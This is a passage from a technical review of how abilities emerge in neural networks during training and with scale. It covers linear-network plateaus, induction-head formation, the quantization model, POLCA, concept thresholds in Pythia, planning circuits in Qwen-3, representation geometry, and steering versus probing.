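*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends several checks before calling a behaviour emergent. These include using a continuous score, separating questions by difficulty, varying the prompts and looking for internal measures of progress that change before the visible jump, though these measures also need checking.

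A fair measure should have no arbitrary cut-off, and its scale should leave room for change at both the weak and the strong end. For a probe, the distance δ is better than accuracy in this respect. Researchers also need enough test examples to detect a weak signal, and a baseline for what the method finds when there is nothing to find. They can get this baseline by running the same probe on an untrained network or by training the probe on random labels.

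Researchers should use the same method across checkpoints and model sizes. Directions drift, so the probe has to be retrained each time, but each new probe should have the same form and be no more able to memorise its training data than the last. For dictionaries, researchers should check that a feature appears at about the same scale under several dictionary sizes and random seeds. They should also report results for several separate training runs, not only a single run or an average.

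The truth curve for Pythia-6.9B passes one of these tests, because its gradual rise is not a product of the AUC scale. AUC doesn't depend on a cut-off, but it can't exceed 1, so it might compress later growth. Under the same assumptions as before, AUC = Φ(δ/√2), so each score can be converted into a distance, δ. This distance reaches about 1.35 standard deviations at the end of training. It passes 10% of that value near step 2,200 and 90% near step 69,000, so the rise spans about 1.5 powers of ten in training steps, compared with 1.4 for the original scores.

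## How gradual parts can make a sudden whole

A jump that remains under a fair metric can still have a gradual cause. If a mechanism works only when several parts are in place, improving any one of them does little to reduce the loss until the others are fairly strong, and then they all improve together. Conversely, total loss can fall smoothly even if the model learns each skill suddenly. A circuit, its parts and the overall loss can therefore follow differently shaped curves in the same training run.

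### Smooth equations with a plateau

The simplest example is a network with no nonlinearity. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) derives how a network learns when each of its two layers only multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. The second layer doesn't let the network compute anything a single matrix couldn't, but it does change how the network learns.

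They divided the task into modes, each of which links one pattern in the inputs to one pattern in the outputs. For a single mode, let *u* be the strength of the connection from the input to the hidden layer, and *v* the strength of the connection from there to the output. The network's overall strength on this mode is a = uv, and training has to raise it to a target *s*. Gradient descent changes the connections as follows, where τ sets the speed of learning:

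τ × rate of change of u = v(s − uv)

τ × rate of change of v = u(s − uv)

The growth of each connection depends on the strength of the other. If both start near zero, neither can grow quickly, and the result is a plateau. (With a target of zero, these are the equations that van Rossem and Saxe used for merging representations.) If the two connections start equal, the overall strength follows an S-shaped curve from its starting value a₀:

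a(t) = s·e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

For a network with a single layer, the corresponding curve has no plateau. It is a(t) = s(1 − e^(−t/τ)) when the strength starts at zero. With s = τ = 1, the formulas give these times:

| Network | Starting strength | Time to reach 10% | Time to reach 50% | Time to reach 90% | From 10% to 90% | Width in powers of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 0 | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 | 2.20 | 1.34 |
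| Two layers | 0.001 | 2.35 | 3.45 | 4.55 | 2.20 | 0.29 |
| Two layers | 0.000001 | 5.81 | 6.91 | 8.01 | 2.20 | 0.14 |

The rise from 10% to 90% takes 2.20 units of time in every row, and only the wait before it differs. A longer plateau makes the same rise look sharper, because the rise takes up a smaller share of the run. By the width test used in earlier sections, the one-layer network learns gradually and both two-layer networks learn suddenly, even though the rise takes equally long in all three. A narrow width on a logarithmic axis is therefore weak evidence that anything happened quickly, since it may only mean that the network started close to zero.

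The strength also grows during the plateau, doubling about every 0.35 units of time while it is small. Starting from 0.000001, it passes 0.0001 at time 2.30 and 0.01 at time 4.61. This growth looks flat on an ordinary plot, but it is a straight upward line on a plot with a logarithmic vertical axis. Researchers get more warning if their measurement can detect weaker signals. Each tenfold improvement in sensitivity makes the first detection about 1.15 units of time earlier, however long the plateau lasts.

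A researcher who knew which connections to measure could also see them growing well before the circuit did anything noticeable. When two connections are each at 10% of their final strength, the circuit's overall strength is at only 1% of its final value, since 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. With three connections at 10%, it would be at 0.1%.

This one mode fits both descriptions because it coalesces from parts that were there from the start, but completes its rise within a narrow window after seeming absent for a long time.

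The exact solution requires uncorrelated inputs, a small learning rate, and small starting weights that are balanced between the layers. Saxe and colleagues found in simulations that it was still a good approximation for networks with random starting weights. A nonlinear network behaved similarly on the one task they tried, but they warn that this probably depends on the problem. The equations show that ordinary gradient descent can produce a plateau and a jump with nothing special happening in between, but they can't show that a particular jump in a language model has this cause.

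A task with several modes produces several transitions. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, use the example of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, and facts such as which of them can move and which can fly. A mode of strength s takes time roughly proportional to 1/s to learn, so the network learns strong modes first. The difference between animals and plants accounts for more of the facts than the difference between birds and fish, so the network separates animals from plants before it separates the canary from the salmon.

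In between, the network's prediction that a salmon can fly rises for a while and then falls, because the network has learned that the canary flies and that canaries and salmon are alike, but not yet how they differ. Someone who tracked only that prediction would see an error appear and then disappear, even though every mode was growing steadily towards its target. A single-layer network learns all its modes at about the same time, and each of its predictions moves steadily towards the right answer.

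### Why an induction head forms suddenly

Induction heads are a good place to look for the same effect in a transformer, because the head that finds the earlier match depends on another head's output. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) studied them in a model with two attention layers, eight heads per layer and no MLPs. Each training sequence contained two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label. The model then saw one of the two characters again and had to give its label. The labels changed at random from sequence to sequence, so memorising each character's label did not help.

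The model had five possible labels to choose from, but its accuracy soon settled at about 50% because it had learned only that the answer was one of the two labels in its context. After a plateau, accuracy jumped to 99.99%. The trained model could also label characters it had never seen. All eight heads in the second layer learned to behave at least somewhat like induction heads, some earlier than others.

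To test whether the jump was the sum of many heads gradually improving, Singh and colleagues trained the model again with only one second-layer head switched on, once for each head. Every head learned the task by itself, in a sudden change after a plateau. The change came later and learning was slower than with all eight heads, so extra heads speed up learning but don't make it sudden.

The heads were also largely interchangeable. The trained model still scored about 98% with only the strongest head left, and about the same when that head alone was removed. Removing any other single head had almost no effect. A researcher who deleted one head at a time to find out when the mechanism formed could easily miss most of the heads performing it.

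Singh and colleagues used a method they call clamping to find out why even a single head forms suddenly. They divided the circuit into three steps: recording the preceding token in the first layer, matching, and copying. They then supplied the correct output of one part from the start of training and watched how the model learned the rest.

| Supplied from the start | Left for the model to learn | What happened to the loss |
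|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All three parts | Plateau, then a change lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| First layer | Matching and copying | A sharper change, lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying | First layer and matching | Short plateau, then a change lasting about 50,000 iterations |
| First layer and copying | Matching | Close to a smooth exponential fall |
| First layer and matching | Copying | Smooth exponential fall |

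The loss had a plateau and a jump when the model had two or more parts to learn, but the plateau nearly or entirely disappeared when it had only matching or only copying to learn. This matches the equations above, where two connections that must grow together produce an S-shaped curve and a single layer approaches its target without delay. None of these runs isolated the first layer, so the evidence for that part is indirect. Clamping the first layer also separated information that would normally overlap in the residual stream, which made the remaining task slightly easier.

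The timing of the jump also depended on how fast the model learned each part. Training on more kinds of character delayed the jump by slowing only matching, while training on more labels delayed it by slowing only copying. Clamping the first layer's output did not separate these two causes, because the model was still learning matching and copying together. The model learned each part alone much faster than the whole circuit, so short clamped runs might let researchers predict how a change in the data will shift a transition.

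These parts may not look gradual in an ordinary training run. As a progress measure for copying, Singh and colleagues gave the model perfect matching at each checkpoint of a normal run and measured how well it could then do the task. Copying appeared to emerge in a jump as well, although it had been smooth in the clamped run. This is probably because accurate copying helps little when a head attends to the wrong label, so copying barely improves until matching has started to work.

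Each part would therefore form gradually if the others were already there. In a normal training run, each part's progress depends on the others, so even a good measurement of each might show several jumps at about the same time. A jump in a progress measure doesn't prove that the part being measured has to form suddenly.

The model in these experiments is tiny, and a full training run took about seven minutes on a 2018 laptop. A separate network that had already learned to recognise objects processed the images first. In the standard setting, each character had only one image, so matching meant finding an identical picture. Singh and colleagues suggest that a larger vocabulary might delay induction heads in real language models by making copying harder, but they did not test this.

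### A smooth loss made of separate skills

Conversely, many sudden changes can add up to a smooth curve. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that a network's knowledge and skills come in discrete chunks, called quanta, and that the network learns the most frequently used ones first. If those frequencies follow a power law, the loss does too, even though each quantum is either learned or not.

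Number the skills from most to least frequent, and suppose that predictions need skill *k* with frequency

p_k = C·k^(−(α+1))

Here *C* and α are positive constants. A model that has learned the first *n* skills makes extra errors only when it needs one of the others. If each missing skill adds the same cost, Δ, whenever it is needed, then the excess loss is the sum of the remaining frequencies times Δ. For large *n*, an integral is a good approximation to that sum:

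excess loss = Δ·(p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …) ≈ ΔC ∫ₙ^∞ k^(−(α+1)) dk = (ΔC/α)·n^(−α)

The excess loss is proportional to *n*^(−α), a smooth power law. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, *n* is proportional to model size, so the excess loss also follows a power law in model size.

With α = 0.34, the exponent for parameters in the scaling law that Arora and Goyal used, halving the excess loss requires nearly eight times as many skills. A model with 10 skills reduces its excess loss by about 3% when it learns the next one, which might be visible on a plot. A model with 1,000 skills reduces it by only about 0.03%. That drop is too small to notice in the loss, even if the model went from lacking the skill completely to having it perfectly in a moment.

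Arora and Goyal's "slow emergence" could therefore conceal skills that are each abrupt.

The loss is equally smooth if skills are learned gradually. Suppose instead that a model of size *n* has learned only the fraction n/(n + k) of skill *k*. This is very slow learning, since a skill goes from 10% to 90% learned as *n* grows by a factor of 81, or 1.9 powers of ten. The excess loss is now ΔΣp_k·k/(n + k). Substituting k = nx turns this into n^(−α) times a different constant, with the same exponent as before, at least when α is below 1.

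A power law in the total loss is therefore not evidence for or against discrete skills. Michaud and colleagues checked their predictions on toy datasets, then used gradients from language models to look for the separate skills behind real scaling curves. The second step is more important because only a breakdown of the loss can show whether skills are discrete.

Breaking the loss down by token may not be enough to reveal sudden changes. Michaud and colleagues noticed that some tokens are "polygenic", meaning that a model needs several skills to predict them. If models acquire those skills at different scales, the loss on such a token falls in several steps, and with enough steps the decline could look gradual. The same problem affects any benchmark question that depends on several kinds of knowledge.

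### Finding jumps under a smooth curve

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, developed a way to separate such skills during training. Their method, POLCA, divides the change in loss between two checkpoints twice, first among individual examples and then among directions in which the model's parameters moved. For an example *x* and a direction *b*, the main term is

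change in loss ≈ (slope of x's loss along b) × (distance the parameters moved along b)

POLCA adds a correction for curvature. It uses the directions in which the overall loss curves most sharply at various points in training, each at right angles to the ones before. Adding up the changes over time gives a separate loss curve for every example along every direction. Kangaslahti and colleagues then group examples whose curves have similar shapes, assuming these examples depend on the same skill.

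They first applied it to a three-layer transformer with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. Some digits of an answer require carrying a 1 from the column to the right. In 457 + 268, for example, the tens digit is 2 rather than 1 because 7 + 8 is more than 9. The researchers measured the loss on 5,000 answer digits every 20 steps.

Grouping digits by their ordinary loss curves mostly sorted them by position, such as hundreds or tens. No group contained more than 51% digits with a carry, which is little better than chance, since 45% of sums of random digits carry a 1 into the tens column. With POLCA, the best group contained 97% digits with a carry. An older method, which divides the loss among individual parameters instead of chosen directions, reached 79%.

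POLCA produces a separate set of groups for each direction, which gives it more chances to find an unusually pure one by luck. But a group that was 90% carries appeared as early as the second direction examined, so luck is unlikely to explain the result. The method seems to have found a real skill that isn't visible in the ordinary loss curves.

It is less clear that the skill arrived abruptly. Kangaslahti and colleagues dated each "breakthrough" with the formula that Chen and colleagues applied to BERT, which gives a date even for a smooth curve. They called a breakthrough hidden if it came after step 1,000, by which point the overall loss had levelled off. By this definition, 35.5% of POLCA's groups had a hidden breakthrough, compared with none of the groups based on ordinary loss. The 35.5% is therefore the share of groups that changed late, and judging how suddenly they changed requires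 looking at the curves.

A more basic difficulty is that any smooth curve is the sum of a sharp one and a remainder, so some way of dividing the loss will always produce jumps. Before grouping, the researchers also discarded the examples whose loss rose along a given direction, on average 2,361 of the 5,000 digits. They consider the direction irrelevant to those examples. But if a sudden fall along one direction cancels a sudden rise along another, the model's actual performance on that example may not have jumped at all. The best protection against this is for the group to have an independent meaning, as it does in the case of carrying.

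The evidence for English is weaker. Kangaslahti and colleagues trained a three-layer model with 40 million parameters on Wikipedia and kept 26 directions along which the average loss fell. Twenty-two of these had at least one group of predictions with a simple grammatical description, such as predictions of "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Some groups changed sharply while their ordinary loss curves stayed smooth. The researchers refined the descriptions by hand after looking at the examples, so they are a weaker check than carrying, which was defined in advance.

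In the two-layer linear network, the strength on a mode passes through every value between zero and the target, yet the curve has a long plateau and a steep rise. This is a counterexample to what Kangaslahti and colleagues suggest, that a breakthrough marks a naturally discrete concept that a model either knows or doesn't, "with little middle ground". A sharp curve for carrying would be compatible with a carrying mechanism that had been growing exponentially since the start of training.

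The method also needs very frequent checkpoints and a lot of compute to calculate curvature. Kangaslahti and colleagues have used it only on small models, and they acknowledge that one direction might combine several concepts, just as one neuron can.

### Comparing the two views at the same level

Much of the disagreement disappears once researchers specify whether they are talking about a part, a circuit or the total loss. The claims that copying can be learned smoothly and that induction heads appear suddenly may both be true of the same model. The remaining disagreement is narrower, about whether a given circuit grew from a weak version of itself or had no such precursor.

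One way to find out is to change the circuit's initial strength. If the circuit grows like a mode in a linear network, making it a thousand times stronger at the start should make the jump happen earlier without changing how long the rise takes. In the example above, this moved the halfway point from 6.91 to 3.45. If the circuit instead depends on an event unrelated to its initial strength, the jump should happen at the same time as before. This test is difficult in a real transformer because researchers would have to strengthen one circuit without also changing everything around it.

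Comparing random seeds is an easier test. In the linear network, the waiting time depends only on the logarithm of the initial strength, so a run that starts ten times weaker reaches the halfway point just 1.15 units later. Steady hidden growth should therefore produce jumps at similar times across seeds. If the jump instead depended on reaching the right arrangement by chance, some runs would jump early and others very late. In Ravfogel and colleagues' small transformer, the truth signal appeared at around the same batch in all five seeds, which favours hidden growth. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a fixed event in the training schedule would also make the runs jump at the same time.

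Clamping, which fixes some parts of a circuit while the model learns the rest, can test more directly whether a jump comes from interaction between parts or from a part that is itself sudden. The truth circuit in that model would be a good candidate, since its signal depends on products of four strengths and should plateau even if each strength could grow smoothly by itself. Researchers could supply three of the strengths from the start and let the model learn the fourth. If the fourth then grew smoothly, the original jump came from each strength's growth depending on the others. If it still stayed at zero and then rose suddenly, either it has smaller interacting parts of its own or that part of the circuit does emerge suddenly.

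## What changes inside models with more training and more parameters

Most of the networks that researchers have fully reverse-engineered are tiny, and many perform only one task. Families of released language models, such as Pythia, provide a more realistic test.

### Concepts missing from smaller models

In *The Birth of Knowledge*, Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) make the clearest claim of a threshold in parameter count. They compared ten Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They fitted a sparse autoencoder to the final 12-billion-parameter model, then measured how many of the autoencoder's features for particular concepts were active in the smaller models. Under 5% of the concepts were active at 160 million parameters, and about 95% at 410 million.

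Sawmya and colleagues identified the jump by looking at the curve, without formally defining a threshold such as the size at which half the concepts are active. The 410-million-parameter model is about 2.6 times the size of the 160-million one, so most of the rise took place within 0.41 powers of ten in parameter count, which is sudden by the width test used in earlier sections. The larger model also has twice as many layers, so the extra depth may matter more than the number of parameters.

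A bigger problem is that every feature came from the largest model's dictionary. Smaller models have narrower activations, so Sawmya and colleagues had to rotate these into the largest model's space before applying the dictionary. Their appendix shows that the quality of this alignment itself rises sharply from 410 million parameters. If the alignment is poor, a small model may represent a concept without activating the largest model's feature for it.

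The earlier formula for a sparse autoencoder shows how this could create a jump. Suppose a concept has a strength of 0.9 in two models, and the penalty λ is 1. If the alignment preserves 90% of that strength along the feature's direction, the recorded value is 0.81 − 0.5 = 0.31. If it preserves only 50%, the value is zero, and the concept seems to be missing. The experiment therefore shows that models with at least 410 million parameters share much of the largest model's feature space, but it doesn't show that smaller models lack the concepts. Training a separate probe for each concept in each model would be a better test of whether they do.

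Sawmya and colleagues also report thresholds in training time, using 25 checkpoints of the 12-billion-parameter model. A dictionary from the finished model has a similar weakness, because it could miss earlier versions of features whose directions shifted during training. The crosscoder study found that most features' directions did shift. The choice of layer matters too, because some features were active in early layers, faded, and became active again in later ones.

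A model can also contain information that its answers don't reflect. *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (2026) examined 18 open models with 1.2 to 32 billion parameters, using 270 pairings of a mythological motif with a culture. The activations formed visible clusters by culture in every model, even when its answers defaulted to Greek and Roman mythology. The plots use the directions that best separate the cultures, which can make the clusters look cleaner than they are. All 18 models also have well over 410 million parameters, so the results can't show whether a threshold exists at that size.

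### A partly working planning mechanism

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, required causal evidence before crediting a model with planning. Take the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is". The best next word is "an" only because "accountant" comes after it. They say that a model plans if its internal representation of "accountant" causes it both to produce that word later (forward planning) and to choose earlier words that fit, such as "an" (backward planning). Predicting a model's future output with a probe isn't enough, because a model that always continues 0, 2, 4, 6 is easy to predict but has no need to plan.

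One study tested five of Alibaba's open Qwen-3 models, with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. When the right article was "a", which is more common in English, every model chose it more than 80% of the time. When the right article was "an", the two smallest models still always chose "a". Accuracy on "an" rose smoothly through the middle sizes and passed 80% only at 14 billion parameters. In a similar task with "is" and "are", smaller models could often work out the number that came next but still chose the wrong verb, as in "there are 1 dog" when one dog was left.

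To trace the mechanism, Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders and predict an MLP's output from its input through a small number of active features. In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" activated other features that promoted "an". They switched off such planning features on prompts a model had answered correctly, and multiplied their activations by five on prompts it had got wrong. Switching the features off made models worse at choosing "an", and boosting them made models much better. Neither change had much effect when the right answer was "a", and boosting random features didn't help.

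Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the vector for "accountant" promotes "an" directly because the two words' vectors are similar. When they boosted the planning features while holding the model's other features fixed, the effect was much weaker, and performance fell as often as it rose. The planning features therefore work largely through the intermediate features that promote "an".

Boosting also worked in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, which suggests that they have a partial version of the same mechanism. Many planning features were active on prompts where these models correctly chose "an", but far fewer were active on prompts where they failed. The 14-billion-parameter model had many active in both cases, while the two smallest models had very few overall. The middle-sized models therefore fail at least partly because they don't activate the planning features reliably.

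This is better evidence for coalescence across model sizes than a smooth accuracy curve would be, because part of the mechanism exists and works in models that often fail the task. But the counts are averages over groups of prompts, so they don't establish that the mechanism strengthens gradually on any one prompt. Planning features might be either fully active or absent on each prompt, with larger models activating them on more prompts. The results also don't show whether the mechanism starts between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters or exists in smaller models but is too weak to detect.

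The size at which a model succeeds also depends on its training. The main experiments used models further trained to follow instructions. At 1.7 billion parameters and above, the versions without that training were better at choosing "an". However, only the instruction-trained versions eventually became good at choosing "is". Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the "an" task is closer to the original training text, while the "is" task involves arithmetic, which instruction training emphasises.

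Planning over a longer distance was much weaker. Hanna and Ameisen gave the models the first line of a rhyming couplet and asked for the second. The 14-billion-parameter model produced a perfect rhyme about 60% of the time. In the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line often changed the final word of the second, so these models planned forward. But the words leading up to the new rhyme suited it no better than the original words, so there was little sign of backward planning. Hanna and Ameisen suspect that backward planning is hard to learn and that models acquire it only after they have exhausted simpler ways of reducing the loss.

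A similar partial mechanism occurs in Google's Gemma 2 family. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) studied questions that require an intermediate fact, such as finding a university's country before giving that country's calling code. The 2-billion-parameter model was less accurate than the 27-billion-parameter one and had a weaker, noisier version of the mechanism for finding the intermediate fact. Because the comparison covers only two sizes, it shows that a precursor exists but not how it grows.

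### Probing models on either side of a jump

If internal reorganisation causes a jump in ability, the two changes should occur at the same scale. A master's thesis from 2026 tested this directly in eight families of open models. It screened 65 tasks in each family with a rule for detecting jumps, then examined 27 subjects from the MMLU exam in more detail, giving 216 combinations of family and subject based on 37 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, linear probes were trained on every layer to measure how much task-relevant information they could recover.

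Where performance jumped strongly, probes could read this information in earlier layers than before, while the layer with the strongest signal moved deeper. These changes tended to coincide with the jump. Where performance improved smoothly, the probes sometimes found a signal in a few layers, but not the broad late-layer signal that accompanied strong jumps. The relationship was a matter of degree and varied between families.

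The design addresses the central question well, but review by a thesis committee is less rigorous than independent peer review. The count of 216 also overstates the evidence, because all 27 subjects use the same multiple-choice format. Zhao and colleagues found that learning this format can itself produce a jump, so one change in a model could show up in every subject.

There were also fewer than five checkpoints per family on average. Even with five, there are only four gaps between checkpoints, so two unrelated changes will fall in the same gap a quarter of the time if each gap is equally likely. Some alignment between changes in ability and in probe scores is also almost guaranteed, because a transformer's last step is a linear readout of its final activation. If the model starts giving correct answers, a linear probe on a late layer should also get better at finding them. A probe score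 that rose before the answers improved would be more informative. The thesis supports a link between jumps in ability and internal change, but not the claim that the internal change is sudden.

### How representations change during training

Checkpoints can be much closer together than model sizes, so they give a better view of a curve's shape. At NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference, Li, Agrawal and colleagues, in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, reported how many dimensions models effectively use as they train. They ran each checkpoint on 15,000 texts and recorded the last layer's activation at the final token of each. They then found the directions along which these activations varied most. If pᵢ is the share of the total variance along direction i, the effective rank is:

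effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

If four directions each have a quarter of the variance, the effective rank is 4. If one direction has 97% and the other three have 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.2, although the activations vary in all four.

Li and colleagues measured this in Pythia models from 160 million to 12 billion parameters and in OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion, from the research institute Ai2. The effective rank went through three phases:

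1. In the *warmup* phase, while the learning rate was rising, it quickly collapsed as the activations concentrated along a few dominant directions.
2. In the *entropy-seeking* phase, it grew by a factor of two to three as the activations spread into more directions.
3. In the *compression-seeking* phase, variance became concentrated along the strongest directions again.

The 7-billion OLMo-2 model seemed to go through further rounds of expansion and compression late in training. The training loss fell almost steadily throughout.

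During the second phase, the Pythia models learned which short sequences of words are common. Their predictions matched the frequencies of word sequences in their training data most closely near the end of that phase. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, rose suddenly, mostly during the third phase, while accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, improved through both the second and third. Li and colleagues think TriviaQA depends more on combining information across a long text than SciQ does, but they describe their findings as mainly correlational.

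These phases fit neither sudden emergence nor gradual coalescence. Effective rank falls, rises and falls again, so there is no single 10%-to-90% rise to measure, and two checkpoints could have the same effective rank even if the model's internal organisation had changed between them. Effective rank also doesn't show which concepts the directions represent. When Li and colleagues kept only the ten strongest directions in Pythia-1B, its accuracy on SciQ fell from 0.838 to 0.225, while removing the strongest directions had little effect. Much of the useful information is therefore in directions with little variance.

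Li and colleagues reproduced all three phases in a simple linear model trained by gradient descent. The phases appeared only when some tokens were more frequent than others and the model had fewer dimensions than tokens, both of which are common in language models. The model first learned to separate the common tokens, and its representation expanded as it became more confident about them. It then separated the rare tokens by reusing directions that were already strong, which concentrated the variance again. If either condition was missing, the representation expanded and then levelled off. A change of phase can therefore happen without any sudden event in training.

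The initial collapse may depend on the weights a model starts with. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) found a collapse followed by an expansion in a randomly initialised model trained on time series, such as successive measurements, instead of text. A model already trained on language seemed to skip the collapse when trained on the same data.

Effective rank describes the overall shape of the activations, whereas *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2026) tracked one known structure in transformers with only about 142,000 parameters. The training data came from a process with three hidden states that emits the symbols A, B and C. To predict the next symbol as well as possible, a model has to work out from the earlier symbols how likely each hidden state is. These three probabilities add to 1, so they correspond to a point in a triangle.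 Earlier research had found that transformers encode this point linearly in their activations.

Farrugia-Roberts trained 16 transformers for 10 million steps each and measured them about 100 times for every tenfold increase in steps. After a short initial period, the excess prediction loss and the error of a linear probe for the three probabilities both fell smoothly, roughly as power laws. If an error is proportional to n^(−E) after n steps, n must grow by 0.95/E powers of ten for the error to fall from 90% to 10% of its starting value. A power law is therefore gradual by the width test unless E is well above 1.

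In one run that continued to 100 million steps, the probe's error reached a minimum, rose, and then began to level off. Farrugia-Roberts suggests that the model was approaching a representation close but not identical to the ideal one. For example, if a number starts at 0 and approaches 1 while the ideal value is 0.95, its squared error falls to zero as it passes 0.95, then rises towards 0.0025 and levels off. This example correctly predicted the levelling off in the run, although it did not match the measured values. It also shows how a probe's score can get worse when the model is only settling on a slightly different solution.

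The experiment connects a smooth scaling curve with the gradual refinement of a specific structure, but it doesn't show that one causes the other. The number of parameters stayed fixed, so the results don't show whether the same structure would improve gradually in larger models.

### Whether better models are better organised

A network can perform well without representing its task in an orderly way. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that draw almost exactly the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's position and returns its colour, so the picture shows its output for every possible input. Each neuron's activity can also be plotted as an image. The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. Kumar and colleagues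 trained the second by gradient descent to copy the first one's output.

The skull is nearly symmetrical. In the Picbreeder network, symmetry appears in early layers, and later neurons build on it. The trained network has 12 layers, but its activity becomes symmetrical only at the output. Changing one weight in the Picbreeder network could make the skull wink or change the height of its mouth, while similar changes to the trained network produced meaningless distortions. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured, because separate mechanisms handle what should be one concept, and entangled, because features that should be independent affect each other.

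This is a clear counterexample to the idea that models that perform equally well must be organised equally well inside. It also means that a rising benchmark score can't establish that representations are becoming more unified. But the evidence that large language models have the same problem is indirect. Kumar and colleagues didn't measure the internals of such models, and relied on odd behaviour and on other researchers' findings, including the local rules found in Othello-GPT.

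In one of Kumar and colleagues' examples, GPT-3 gave the right total for 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but gave 10 for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. They take this as clear evidence that GPT-3 used different algorithms for the two questions. But it could have used a single adding mechanism for both and passed the numbers of animals to it less accurately. GPT-4 answers both correctly, which could mean that it has unified its ways of adding or only that it has more separate ones that work.

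The skull network also had little need to learn symmetry, because it trained on every part of the only picture it had to draw. A language model encounters the same regularity in many contexts. Van Rossem and Saxe's merging experiments show that gradient descent can unify representations in small networks under some conditions. Kumar and colleagues accept that training on many skulls might unify the representation, "either gradually or quickly", but they did not test this. They also argue that fracture could persist in subjects where data are scarce, such as new areas of science.

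Hanna and Ameisen conclude from the internals of Qwen-3 models that these models acquire planning piecemeal, with different circuits for choosing an article and completing a couplet. That resembles fracture, although the two tasks may differ enough to need different circuits. Either way, improvement on several planning tasks doesn't imply that a single planning mechanism grows with scale.

### Telling a steep curve from a step

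Ten Pythia sizes are a lot for this field, but they cover nearly three powers of ten, which leaves only about three models in each. Sawmya and colleagues' result shows why this matters. A smooth S-shaped curve can pass through 5% at 160 million parameters and 95% at 410 million. So can a step at any size in between. For example, with a step at 300 million:

| Parameters | Concepts active, smooth curve | Concepts active, step at 300 million |
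|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 5% | 5% |
| 200 million | 18% | 5% |
| 256 million | 50% | 5% |
| 320 million | 80% | 95% |
| 410 million | 95% | 95% |

The two curves agree at both sizes Sawmya and colleagues tested. A model with about 256 million parameters would distinguish them, if it were trained on the same data with several random seeds and measured with a method that works equally well at every size. The PolyPythias models already include ten seeds each at 160 and 410 million parameters, which could at least show how much the result varies on either side of that size.

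Testing only a few model sizes also makes it hard to establish that a property doesn't change with size. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) measured the overlap between how six Pythia models read and write information, and found a rank correlation with model size of 0.37, which is far from significant (p = 0.49). But the paper cautions that six models are too few to conclude that the overlap stays constant. With six models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the usual 5% level. With four, even a perfect correlation isn't significant. Two of the 24 possible orders are perfectly rising or falling, so a perfect correlation would occur by chance about 8% of the time.

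Adding models from other families doesn't fully solve the problem, because they differ in more than size. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) measured how attention decays in Pythia models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, then compared Pythia with OPT and GPT-2 models of similar size. The apparent effect of scale turned out to be a difference between families. The planned test was for a steady trend, but a curve that changed direction was later found to fit better. The paper treats that curve as a hypothesis for future work, which is sensible with so few points to fit.

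These studies also cover a limited range of model sizes, so their results would not show a mechanism that first forms above 32 billion parameters. The largest model in which Hanna and Ameisen traced circuits has 14 billion parameters, while GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020. They could test the 32-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model only on its behaviour, because no suitable transcoders were available. The strongest current models are far more capable than any of the open models in these studies, and their developers seldom release the weights and checkpoints needed to repeat the experiments.

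## What steering a feature shows that reading it does not

Most of the measurements in the last section read information from a model's activations without changing them, which leaves open whether the model uses that information. *Representation Without Control* (2026) warns that a linear probe may read a property that has no causal connection to the model's output. According to Barez and colleagues, probing research between 2016 and 2019 produced a rich catalogue of information present in activations, and researchers still need to consider carefully what its presence shows.

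Steering tests this by changing the activations. In the usual method, the steering vector v is a difference of means, like the truth probe at the start of the report: the average activation with a concept minus the average without it. Researchers add a multiple of v while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the push, and a negative α pushes away from the concept.

### A property that the model ignores

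Suppose an activation has only two numbers, h = (x, y). For true statements y is 1, and for false ones it is −1. The other number, x, varies for unrelated reasons and has the same average in both groups. The next layer computes the model's score for answering "TRUE" as:

score = 3x

A probe that checks the sign of y is right every time. Steering with the vector v = (0, 2) changes the activation to (x, y + 2α), but the score is still 3x for every α. At α = 100, the probe strongly classifies the statement as true, yet the model gives the same answer as before.

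Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, looked for unused information in 16 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They trained a probe on one model's activations to predict whether that model would answer a question correctly, then applied the probe to another model, where it was right 66% of the time. They then removed the part of the activations that best predicted correctness. Only 1.5% of the models' answers changed, or 5.5% in a test on questions that most of the models had answered correctly. Usama and Chang conclude that the models share information about correctness but don't act on it.

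The experiment is weaker evidence than it appears from those figures. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9% of the time, so the probe had found very little information to remove. The probe also predicted whether a model would answer correctly, not which answer it would give, so removing that information could leave the answer unchanged.

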